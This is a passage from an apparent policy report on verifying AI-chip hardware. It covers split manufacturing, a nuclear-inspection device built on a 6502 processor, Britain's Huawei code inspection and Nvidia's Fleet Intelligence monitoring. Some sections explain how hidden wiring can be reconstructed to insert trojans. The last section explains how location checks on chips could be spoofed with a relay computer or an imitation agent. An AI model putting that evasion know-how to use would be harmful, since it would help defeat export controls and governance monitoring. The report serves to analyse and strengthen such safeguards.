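| Design | High | High |
| Verification of the design | Medium | Medium to high |
| Making the masks | Low | Medium to low |
| Making the wafers | Low | Medium to low |
| Packaging | High | High |
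| Testing the finished chip | High | High |
| Configuration and software | High | High |

By this estimate, the Pentagon had concentrated on two of the safest stages. The ratings are expert judgements and assume an adversary who has to get past a commercial factory's own controls. A buyer who suspects the factory's management, or the government that regulates it, would rate the wafer stage as less safe, because the people under suspicion would also be keeping the records.

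Two design teams tested the approach by producing three chips at two foundries. Both foundries supplied the data the government requested, but their reluctance to share trade secrets was a major barrier. In a separate project for satellite-navigation receivers, the government received incomplete design files because outside companies owned some circuit blocks, so its laboratories had difficulty rebuilding and checking the design. A regulator trying to examine a commercial AI chip would probably face the same obstacle.

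The Pentagon now combines the two methods. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) allows its branches to use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" or other risk-based methods approved by the branch's head. In August 2026 the NSA published detailed advice for custom chips. According to Rambus, a company that sells chip-security technology, the advice still requires accredited suppliers unless a programme asks for a waiver, and recommends extra checks wherever accredited suppliers do not cover the whole process. The advice does not cover firmware and is mainly for packages that contain a single die, whereas Nvidia's Blackwell contains more than one.

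### Made in Arizona, packaged in Taiwan

The United States is also paying to bring advanced chip production onto its own territory. In 2024 the Pentagon took charge of Secure Enclave, a $3 billion programme with Intel to make advanced chips for the military. In July 2026 Intel completed a separate Pentagon-backed prototype programme tied to 18A, one of its newest processes (Hsiao, 2026, in *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*). That summer the Pentagon invited offers for contracts worth up to $500 million with several foundries. The foundries must be in the continental United States, according to Jamison (2026), in *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*.

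TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes most advanced AI chips. Its first Arizona factory, which uses a 4 nm process, was increasing production in July 2026. A second was due to receive its equipment at the end of 2026 and a third in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

The Arizona factory has made dies for Nvidia's GB300, a version of Blackwell. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that TSMC then sends them to Taiwan for packaging. There TSMC joins the processor dies to stacks of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*. Someone at this stage could swap a die or tamper with the connections between the processor and its memory. Coleman's panel rated the risk of alteration higher in packaging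 than in wafer production, so moving only the wafer factory to Arizona leaves one of the more exposed steps abroad.

TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona, and in June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand packaging and testing in the United States. Government support for research has been less steady. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had cancelled or paused the awards in its national packaging programme.

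### Hiding the wiring from the first factory

Split manufacturing is a way to use an advanced factory without trusting it. A chip has transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. One factory makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, for example the first three. A second factory adds the rest to the unfinished wafers. The smallest features are at the bottom, so the second factory can be older and cheaper, and a government is more likely to have one it trusts.

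The first factory can see every gate and the short wires between neighbouring gates, but not the longer connections. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) describes this view as a "sea of largely unconnected gates". Someone at that factory who wanted to insert a trojan would not know which gates check a signature and which belong to a counter. This protection depends on the second factory being trustworthy, and usually on assembly and testing being trustworthy too.

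IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, promoted the idea through its Trusted Integrated Chips programme, announced in 2011. Several teams then showed that two factories could together make a working chip, even with a complex design. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) gives the example of an FPGA that runs without a central clock. It was harder to determine whether splitting production kept the wiring secret from the first factory.

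If the split cuts 20 connections, and each of 20 outputs leads to one of 20 inputs, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to join the missing wires. An attacker can narrow these down because design software puts connected gates close together to keep the wires short, and the visible part of a cut wire often points towards its destination. The attacker can also rule out connections that would overload a gate or create a pointless loop.

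*Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) used such clues to correctly restore 96% of the missing connections in its test circuits. At that rate, someone copying a design with 1,000 hidden connections would still get about 40 wrong, and the copied chip would probably not work. But a saboteur may need only three particular connections. If each guess has an independent 0.96 chance of being right, the chance of getting all three is 0.96³, or about 0.88.

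Researchers have since proposed several defences:

- *Move the gates.* *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) changes the placement so that distance reveals less. This cut the success of a newer attack by a factor of about five for a split above the first metal layer, but by less than two above the third.
- *Lay out a false circuit.* In *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018), the software places and wires a deliberately wrong version of the design, and the upper layers restore the right one. The attacks tested on it recovered none of the altered connections.
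- *Lock the gates.* *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* adds gates that work properly only with a secret key, which the second factory wires into the upper layers.

All of these slow the chip down and increase its power use because they lengthen its wires, either by placing connected gates further apart or by sending signals up to the higher layers and back. *Building Trusted ICs Using Split Fabrication* (Vaidyanathan et al., 2014) reported, based on 130 nm test chips, that splitting directly above the first metal layer was secure and added negligible area and delay. However, the second factory then has to make nearly all the wiring, including fine wires that must line up exactly with the first factory's work. At 4 nm, only an advanced factory could do that, and a government with access to one it trusted would have little need to split production.

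This method is also less reliable for open hardware, because most of these defences depend on the first factory not knowing the circuit. If the designers have published the RTL, an attacker can derive a similar netlist and look for the part of the layout that fits it. Imeson and colleagues (2013) defended against a stronger attacker, who has the complete netlist, by moving enough wires to the trusted layers that each gate looked the same as at least *k* − 1 others. With *k* = 8, an attacker who wanted to alter one particular gate would have a one-in-eight chance of choosing it, or would have to alter all eight. Hiding more wires improves the protection but raises the cost.

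### No factory that both sides trust

The US government trusts an accredited factory because Americans with clearances run it, US agencies inspect it and US law can punish anyone who tampers with its products. The same facts give the Chinese government reason to distrust it, since the clearance rules keep Chinese inspectors out and the agencies that supervise the factory are the ones China would expect to order a backdoor. The US government would have just as much reason to distrust a factory that the Chinese government controlled.

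Even if a factory gave both governments the same complete production records, a government that suspected it of inserting a circuit would also suspect it of editing the records. Moving TSMC's production to Arizona reassures American buyers about supply, but it also puts the factory under American jurisdiction, which would make Chinese buyers more nervous. Taiwan is not neutral either, because it depends on American weapons and China claims it as territory.

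Splitting production between the rivals would not stop either from tampering with the chip. Suppose an American factory made the transistors and a Chinese one added the upper wiring. Both governments would need the full design to check that it did what they had agreed, so both factories would know it too. The American factory could hide a complete trojan in the lower layers, and the Chinese factory could connect the wires differently. Split manufacturing was meant for a designer who trusts one factory and not the other, but here each side distrusts a different one.

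Each state could make its own copy of a simple chip from the same public design. An AI chip's usage report would count only if both states' chips agreed, much as Apple requires two independent roots of trust on servers it did not build. Either state could still cause a dispute by making its own chip give the wrong answer. This approach is far less practical for the AI chip itself, because both states would need factories capable of making it.

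### A radiation detector with a 1970s processor

Nuclear disarmament researchers have faced the same problem for more than 30 years. If two states agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector has to confirm that each object presented is a real warhead. The inspector could do this by measuring the object's radiation, but the full measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and displays only "pass" or "fail".

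The state that owns the warhead, called the host, fears that the inspection device will leak the measurement. The inspector fears that the host has built in a hidden switch that makes a fake warhead pass. According to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019), several governments and laboratories have built prototypes of such devices, but none has satisfied both sides. The owner and the regulator of an AI chip have much the same fears.

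Kütt and Glaser built their inspection device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, and its MOS 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s. They argue it is implausible that the processor's makers, working before anyone had designed the inspection device, hid something in it that could defeat a warhead inspection decades later. Any such trojan would also have had to escape notice ever since, though enthusiasts have photographed the 6502's circuit, reconstructed its complete diagram and built a working replica from separate transistors. The processor has only 4,237 transistors, which leaves little room for anything extra.

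The large supply of old chips also makes sabotage harder. The current manufacturer estimates that as many as ten billion 6502s may exist. Each side could buy old computers from private sellers in different countries without revealing their purpose, and the two sides could then choose one computer at random. To sabotage it in advance, a government would have had to tamper with a large share of the computers on the second-hand market before it knew there would be an inspection.

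The device works by comparison:

1. A crystal gives off a flash when a gamma ray hits it, and a sensor turns the flash into an electrical pulse. The height of the pulse depends on the energy of the ray.
2. A custom circuit board converts each height into a number, and the 6502 counts how many pulses fall into each of 256 energy channels. It stops after 262,144 pulses. At about 2,000 a second this takes a little over two minutes.
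3. The program corrects the energy scale using a known peak from thorium welding rods wrapped around the crystal.
4. It merges the channels into 12 broad bands and compares them with a template, the counts from an object that both sides accept as genuine.

If M is the measured count in a band and T the template's count, the program calculates

χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (M − T)² / T

A band with 400 counts in the template and 440 in the measurement adds 40²/400, or 4, to the total. The object passes if the total is below an agreed limit, which Kütt and Glaser set at 100 for their test.

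The test used small cobalt-60 sources in place of a genuine warhead, and the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added as the false one. The results from 150 measurements of each formed two clearly separate groups. The detector's energy readings were about as good as those of a modern commercial system. These results show that the old processor is fast enough for the job. Real warheads of the same type will differ slightly from one another, however, and the two states would have to negotiate the limit.

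The prototype still contains some modern parts, so the host and the inspector would also have to trust its custom circuit boards, whose diagrams are public, and the bought-in components on them, such as the high-voltage supply module. Companies still manufacture the 6502, so someone could make an altered copy today and pass it off as old. Kütt and Glaser therefore want ways to confirm a chip's age or to use X-rays to compare it with the known circuit. They are also considering replacing memory chips with punched cards, so that people could read the program directly.

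### What such a simple chip could monitor

Nobody could build an AI chip this way. An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502 and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. The 6502 runs at one million clock cycles per second and needs at least two cycles to add two small numbers, so it would take more than 60 years to do as many additions as the H100 performs operations in one second. The age argument also fails for AI chips, because their makers and the intelligence services that might want a backdoor know that governments want to monitor or restrict the chips.

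A small device beside the AI chips might still use old parts. It could handle a few thousand readings a second from a simple sensor, as the radiation detector does, but it could not read the traffic on a fast network cable, because a 400-gigabit link carries 50,000 bytes for every tick of the 6502's clock. Suppose a company has promised to run a data centre at no more than half power. The device could measure the current in the supply cables, compare it with the agreed limit and light a green or red lamp. The lamp would show the inspector whether the company had kept its promise, while the detailed record, which might reveal commercial or military activity, would stay inside the device.

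Such a device would be much less informative than a meter on the chip. Inspectors could not tell from its power readings whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. An owner could also run another cable around the sensor, so inspectors would have to check the wiring and seal the device in place. The device would suit inspection visits better than remote monitoring, because a report sent over the internet needs a signature and a computer from the early 1980s has no protected place to keep the private key. Some governance designs therefore put a more capable monitoring processor next to the AI chip, which raises the same question of who makes that processor.

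## Huawei's source code under British inspection

A government can ask a foreign vendor to show its source code even if it cannot control the vendor's factory. From 2010 Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, let British inspectors read the code of products used in Britain's phone and broadband networks. The inspectors found hundreds of flaws, which the British authorities did not believe the Chinese state had caused. But for years the inspectors could not show that the code they read matched the code running in the networks. In 2020 the government ordered Huawei out of Britain's 5G mobile networks.

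### A laboratory inside the company

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, and Huawei provided its budget and posts. Its staff, 38 people at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort while the government vetted them, which typically took six months. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and one in 2018.

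Huawei paid for the centre, but the British government directed it. GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products mattered to national security and wanted HCSEC to examine each of them at least every two years. The inspectors kept the source code in a building that British security teams and Huawei had both approved, and built copies of the operators' networks there for testing. They sent their findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. But if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details while the operators protected themselves, as they did in 2019.

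An Oversight Board began supervising the centre in 2014. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the head of the NCSC chaired it and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members included two managers from Huawei's British subsidiary, government officials and the security chiefs of BT and Vodafone. GCHQ had the final word if members disagreed, but all of them, including those from Huawei, approved each report from 2018 to 2021 and the criticism in it.

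The government also paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. The auditors found only small lapses. In 2019, for example, three reports on low-impact flaws reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators received them. The audit did not cover the quality of the technical work, which GCHQ judged itself.

### Why the code did not match the network

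The inspectors first tried to match Huawei's source to its shipped files in 2011. They failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent them only the source for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide all the code and the build environments, and it finished resending the code in 2017, three months early. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the inspectors had been reading incomplete source for about six years.

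Even with the full source, the inspectors could not repeat Huawei's builds. They chose four products from different product lines for a trial, and after considerable work on both sides, one, a piece of broadband equipment, built consistently. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that were not in use in Britain. The inspectors had also set an easier target than a reproducible build, since their file only had to be equivalent to Huawei's and they could accept differences they could explain.

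According to the Board's *Annual Report 2019* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019), Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of date and gave different output for the same input, and two components with the same version number could contain different code. HCSEC had reported many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings. The Board concluded that there was "no end-to-end integrity in the products as delivered by Huawei". HCSEC and the NCSC decided that Huawei would do better to rebuild the whole process than to keep matching products one at a time.

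These problems changed the Board's verdict only slowly. In 2017 the Board already knew about the incomplete source code and unrepeatable builds, but the summary of that year's report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2017), still describes the risks to national security as "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the Board said for the first time that it could provide "only limited assurance" that they were.

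### Seventy copies of one library

The NCSC's engineers looked at Huawei's live development systems during a Board meeting in Shanghai in June 2018. They searched Huawei's database for OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library that encrypts network traffic, and found that the company allowed its developers to use an unmanageable number of versions, including some with known security holes.

HCSEC then compared two releases of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations. The later release was supposed to include the company's improvements:

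| OpenSSL in the base-station software | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 versions | 6, from 2 versions |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 versions | 17, from 3 versions |
| Fragments | From 10 versions | From 10 versions |

The number of copies had fallen sharply, but the later release still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. When a library exists in dozens of places, a developer who fixes one copy can easily miss the others.

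The inspectors also checked how the software copied data in memory. Unsafe copying functions do not check whether the data fits, so an attacker who sends too much may overwrite neighbouring memory and take control of the device. Huawei's own rules had required safer functions since 2013. In the software for a circuit board that handles traffic from untrusted sources, the inspectors found over 5,000 calls to safe versions of the basic copying function and over 600 calls to unsafe versions, which made up about 11% of the total. Of the calls to functions that copy text, 22% were unsafe.

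In some places, the developers had defined a function with "SAFE" in its name that called the unsafe version. A reviewer who skimmed the source would think the code followed the rules. The Board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

Many of Huawei's circuit boards also ran an old operating system from another company. Normal support for that system was due to end in 2020, but Huawei planned to support the products for longer. All programs on the system shared one memory space, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest. Huawei bought extended support, but this did not change the system's design.

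In a mailing-list post, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, Gilmore (2020) objected that these flaws were typical of the industry. The Board's figures are not enough to test this claim, because the Board inspected only Huawei and published nothing comparable about its main rivals, Ericsson and Nokia. A vendor that opens its code to inspection may look worse than one that keeps its code closed, just because outsiders can count its mistakes.

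### What improved

Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it developed software. The Board called this "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". The next two reports were the *Annual Report 2020* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020) and the *Annual Report 2021* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021). Each report covers the previous calendar year's technical work:

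| Report | Products examined | Builds matched to source | The Board's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | 1 | "Only limited assurance" |
| 2019 | 39 | 1, with more being checked | Limited assurance and "no material progress" |
| 2020 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance and "limited progress" |
| 2021 | 24, during the pandemic | 8 | Progress on individual problems but "no overall improvement" in quality |

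With the eight matches in the 2020 report, inspectors could at last link some products in British networks to the source code they had read. But the Board called this work "a bespoke project", because Huawei's ordinary build process still did not produce matching files. Huawei promised that from December 2020 it would provide matching files for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain.

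It also made progress with the old operating system. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards, and they dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% still to be updated or replaced.

In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in broadband equipment that an attacker could reach from the customer's side. Huawei fixed them on time, but its patch added a command that switched off other protections. That year Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and HCSEC had to analyse each separately. Huawei said they all came from a global product line, but the Board had seen no evidence of this, so the inspectors could not rely on any other country's analysis.

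### Why Britain removed Huawei

In January 2020 the government let Huawei keep a limited role in the 5G network, barring it from the most sensitive parts and capping its share of the rest at 35%. The NCSC already classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2020) summarised the NCSC's reasons: Chinese law could force Huawei to harm Britain, China had a history of cyberattacks, Huawei's engineering was poor, and US restrictions might affect its products. Inspecting the code could provide evidence only about the engineering.

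On 15 May the United States tightened those restrictions. Without a US licence, factories anywhere in the world could no longer supply Huawei with chips of its own design if they had used controlled US technology to make them. In its published analysis, the NCSC explained how this undermined the inspections as well as Huawei's supply of parts:

- HCSEC was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the US sanctions list. The new rule appeared to stop Huawei from sending it products, designs and firmware files to examine.
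- Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or develop its own tools for making chips. The NCSC expected hurried redesigns to make the quality problems worse.
- The inspectors would have had to check these untested tools too, and HCSEC could not hire enough people. The NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the new equipment.

Huawei and the NCSC solved the first problem in November 2020 by moving HCSEC into a separate company that was not on the list, but they had no solution to the others.

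On 14 July ministers banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) gives the US sanctions as the reason and does not mention a backdoor. *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* (Johnston, 2020) reported that the decision would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by as much as three years.

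The NCSC had advised against buying redesigned 5G equipment, but its plan would have continued to cover equipment already in use. It concluded that removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks would be riskier than keeping the existing equipment. Ministers went further than the NCSC's advice on 5G. Meyer (2020) wrote in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment* that they had given in to pressure from the United States and from members of their own party.

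The ban became legally binding in October 2022, when the government sent directions to 35 operators (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). The government has since replaced the Oversight Board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### Did the inspection work?

The Board called its discoveries "an indication of the model working properly", and Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* repeats the phrase. There is a good case for this view, because operators learned about hundreds of flaws each year, and in 2020 Huawei repaired every vulnerability that HCSEC reported. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), by the law firm Skadden, called the 2019 findings the most detailed public concerns that any national government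 had raised about the security of Huawei's products.

The inspection did not earn Huawei the government's trust. The company's position in Britain collapsed between January and July 2020, although its code had not become worse. Better code would not have changed Chinese law or Huawei's access to chips.

But the inspection also influenced the NCSC's decisions about the equipment. It was willing to keep older products partly because HCSEC's inspectors understood their defects, and it rejected newer ones partly because the inspectors might never understand them. The extent of the ban was a political decision, while the US rule made it much harder to produce evidence in Huawei's favour. An inspection centre for AI chips could face the same difficulty if a third country's export rules covered the chip's design files or the tools used to make it.

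Huawei (2019) announced that the 2019 findings confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, which the evidence did not support. The Board had written only that the NCSC did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. The inspectors could not rule out a backdoor by reading the source code because they could not match it to the shipped files. An ordinary programming mistake can also be as useful to an attacker as a deliberate backdoor, and it is easier to explain away.

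### Kaspersky and Microsoft

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, tried a similar approach after the US government ordered federal agencies in 2017 to remove its products. It opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018 and later opened more in other countries. Government and business customers can visit the centres to read its source code, examine its updates and rebuild its software to compare it with the public versions.

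In June 2024 the US Commerce Department nevertheless banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and, from late September, from sending updates to American users. The department argued that Russia could compel Kaspersky to hand over data, install malicious software or withhold updates, and that the company's proposed safeguards were not enough. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives constant updates, so reviewing its current code cannot rule out a harmful update later.

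Microsoft has let approved governments read the source code of Windows since 2003. China joined the programme that year, and Microsoft later opened a centre in Beijing for these reviews. Still, the Financial Times reported in 2019 that China had ordered government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. China also wanted to support its own industry and protect itself against US sanctions, so the order does not show that its reviewers had found anything wrong in the code.

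### Inspection by invitation and public source

In all three cases the vendor decided who could read the code and under what conditions. Members of the Oversight Board had to keep the information they received confidential. The public could read that Huawei's software contained 70 copies of OpenSSL but could not inspect the code to verify this. Outsiders likewise could not repeat the Skipjack panel's tests. Other countries also had to rely on inspectors whom British intelligence had vetted. Nvidia has faced Chinese questions about backdoors. If it opened such a centre in Beijing, the centre's findings would probably convince few people in Washington.

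Anyone can examine public source without the vendor's permission, and reproducible builds let reviewers in different countries confirm that they are discussing the same product. This would have solved some of the problems in Banbury:

| Problem | Would reproducible public firmware have removed it? |
|---|---|
| Huawei supplied only part of the source | Yes; outsiders could not have rebuilt the shipped file without the rest |
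| Inspectors could not match source to shipped files | Yes |
| Operators used different versions of one product | No, but reviewers could have compared the versions and shared the work with other countries |
| The code contained old libraries and unsafe functions | No; more people could have found them, but Huawei would still have had to fix them |
| The old operating system belonged to another company | No; Huawei could not have published its source without the owner's permission |
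| US rules restricted what HCSEC could receive | In part; US export controls generally exempt published source code, but not the equipment itself |
| Huawei lost access to chips | No |
| Chinese law could force Huawei to sign a harmful update | No, though a public log would have made a secret update harder |

The inspectors would also have had more hardware to check even if the source code had been published. In late 2019 HCSEC began to examine products in which Huawei had replaced American components. The Board expected these products to require much more hardware analysis, and warned that the extra work might limit how many products Britain could use.

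## Nvidia, the backdoor accusation and the open-source monitoring agent

Nvidia has faced much the same suspicion in China as Huawei faced in Britain. In July 2025 a Chinese regulator accused the company of selling chips with location tracking and a remote off-switch. Nvidia denied this but gave outsiders no way to check the denial. It later released monitoring software with public source code, and at the end of November 2026 it announced that some foreign customers would have to use the software.

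### The accusation and the evidence

The dispute followed the Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced in May 2025. The bill would require AI chip makers to include a way to verify a chip's location before exporting it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Reuters also reported that the technology already existed. Two people who knew Google's operations said the company tracked its own AI chips across its data centres for security.

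On 31 July, China's cyberspace regulator said it had summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had made weak enough to sell in China under US export rules. The regulator said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). American politicians had said publicly that chips could carry location checks, so the regulator may have taken a proposal for future chips as a description of existing ones.

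| Claim | Public evidence | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|
| The H20 tracks its location | No details in the regulator's announcement | Record everything the computer sends; a dormant function would not show up |
| Someone can shut the H20 down remotely | No details in the announcement | Run the chip without any network; this would expose a chip that needs regular permission to work, but not one waiting for a secret command |
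| The H20 has no backdoor | Nvidia's word | Read the open parts of the driver; most of the firmware and the circuit design are closed |

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, was sceptical of the accusation because of the missing details, according to a reader's comment under Schneier's post. Other readers pointed out that an AI chip sits inside a computer and does not handle its network connection. A data centre that blocks outside traffic would therefore stop both a location report and a shutdown command. A chip could be built to stop working unless it kept receiving permission, but its owners would soon notice.

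Outsiders still cannot rule out a hidden function, because Nvidia has not fully documented the control registers of the H100, which is from the same generation as the H20. Chinese laboratories could have taken H20s apart to look for extra circuits, but no such discovery is publicly known, and the accusation remains unproven.

### What Nvidia's denial covers

Nvidia replied on 5 August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in control would be a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It did not object to optional software such as a phone's remote-wipe function, because the user controls it.

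The warning about single points of failure is reasonable, but Nvidia's signing key is already one. Anyone who holds the key can sign new firmware for every chip that trusts it, so an update could add a kill switch to a chip that has none today.

Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip, and wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with its software. But the flaw Matt Blaze found in 1994 let users escape the government's access, and did not let strangers listen to their calls. Clipper is a better example of Nvidia's other point, that built-in access makes customers distrust a product. Nvidia's objection to "secret" backdoors does not apply to Clipper's access, which the government announced, or to a location check that Congress orders by public law.

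Nvidia listed independent validation among the requirements of good security, but it named no outside laboratory that had examined the H20 and did not offer to open the firmware.

### What China bought afterwards

China did not completely ban Nvidia's chips after the accusation. In January 2026 it allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful relative of the H20. Four people told Reuters about the decision, according to a photo caption in the Washington Examiner, which describes Beijing as balancing its need for AI chips against the growth of its own industry. After some months of uncertainty, Nvidia confirmed an order and began restarting production, Tom's Hardware reported.

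By early December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. It still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It is unclear how far each government's decisions caused the H200 sales to stop.

Letting China's largest technology companies depend on Nvidia's chips would have been a strange decision if the regulator had been convinced that Nvidia could shut them down. China could have accepted that risk for commercial work and barred the chips from military use. But there is no sign that Nvidia gave the regulator new technical evidence before the January approval. Industrial policy better explains the limited purchases, since they give Chinese AI companies computing power while leaving demand for domestic chips.

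Beijing's public complaints in 2026 were also partly economic. In July it denounced new American chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

This evidence is thin, and the two motives overlap. A government that fears a foreign signing authority has a security reason to support its own chip makers. Nvidia could answer some of the security objections by publishing its firmware, but China might still limit purchases of its chips.

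### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, as it is now called, which is optional software for monitoring large numbers of its data-centre chips. Customers would install it themselves, and Nvidia promised to publish the source code of the part that runs on their computers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia at first would not formally confirm that the software could locate hardware, although it had demonstrated this privately. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

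The service became generally available in 2026, free of charge. Nvidia describes an agent, a small program on the host computer, that sends readings to the company's cloud. The readings include power use, temperature, how busy each chip is, and memory and network errors. The owner sees them on a dashboard, grouped by data centre. The agent is read-only, so it cannot change the computer's settings or stop a chip.

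An owner can read the agent's source or save a sample of its output to see what it sends. This helps protect against hidden spying by the agent, but the readings still go to Nvidia. The company also collects anonymous fault data across all its customers to predict failures. An owner who considers the amount of computation it runs a trade secret has to trust Nvidia's cloud service or not use it.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, in order to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software had previously been optional for them. Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia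 export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

### One integrity check, step by step

Fleet Intelligence also checks whether a chip is genuine and runs the firmware that Nvidia expects. It does this daily or when the owner asks:

1. The agent uses Nvidia's open-source attestation kit to request the chip's measurements.
2. The chip signs the measurements with its private key. Certificates link this key to Nvidia's root of trust.
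3. The agent sends the signed measurements to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service compares them with Nvidia's Reference Integrity Manifests, which are lists of expected values. Nvidia generates these lists when it builds the chip's video BIOS, a part of its firmware.
5. The service returns a pass or a fail, and the result appears on the owner's dashboard.

An owner who does not trust the attestation service can compare the measurements with Nvidia's lists directly. But Nvidia still supplies the expected values, so a match does not show what the firmware does.

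Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The integrity check therefore does not cover Hopper chips, which include the H100, the H200 and the H20, the model that started the dispute. An H100 can produce signed reports in other ways, but the service does not check them.

### Which parts of Nvidia's system are open

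When Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence, the code it listed as open included the agent, the attestation kit and two monitoring tools, GPUd and DCGM. All of this code runs on the host computer rather than on the chip's own control processors.

| Part | What outsiders can examine | What depends on Nvidia's word |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence agent | The source | What the cloud service does with the readings |
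| Attestation kit, GPUd and DCGM | The source | Little, for an owner who builds the tools himself |
| Driver on the host computer | The parts that Nvidia has opened | What the other parts do |
| Firmware inside the chip | For most of it, the signed files and their hashes at best | What the code does |
| ROM and circuits | A finished chip under a microscope | That the design contains no hidden function |
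| The chip's private key | The certificates for the matching public key | That nobody copied the private key at the factory |
| Expected measurements | The values | That they belong to harmless firmware |
| Attestation service | Its results | That it treats every chip by the same rules |

It is unclear which of the closed firmware files Nvidia also encrypts. If Nvidia released every file unencrypted, as Apple does with its server bootloader, outsiders could at least study the machine code, even if the source stayed closed.

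A governance mechanism meant to resist the chip's owner would have to be partly in this closed layer. As a founder of Caliptra, Nvidia has already supported publishing a root of trust, but it has not published most of the firmware on its own AI chips.

### How reliably can software locate a chip?

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. It judges whether they are at authorised sites from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delays are useful because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second:

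maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later. Whatever replied is at most 500 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip appear further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

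The calculation locates the device that sent the reply, which may not be the chip. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer the messages while the chips ran in Shenzhen. The agent's public source code would make it easier to write a program that imitates the agent and sends plausible temperature and power readings, though keeping the code closed would only delay this.

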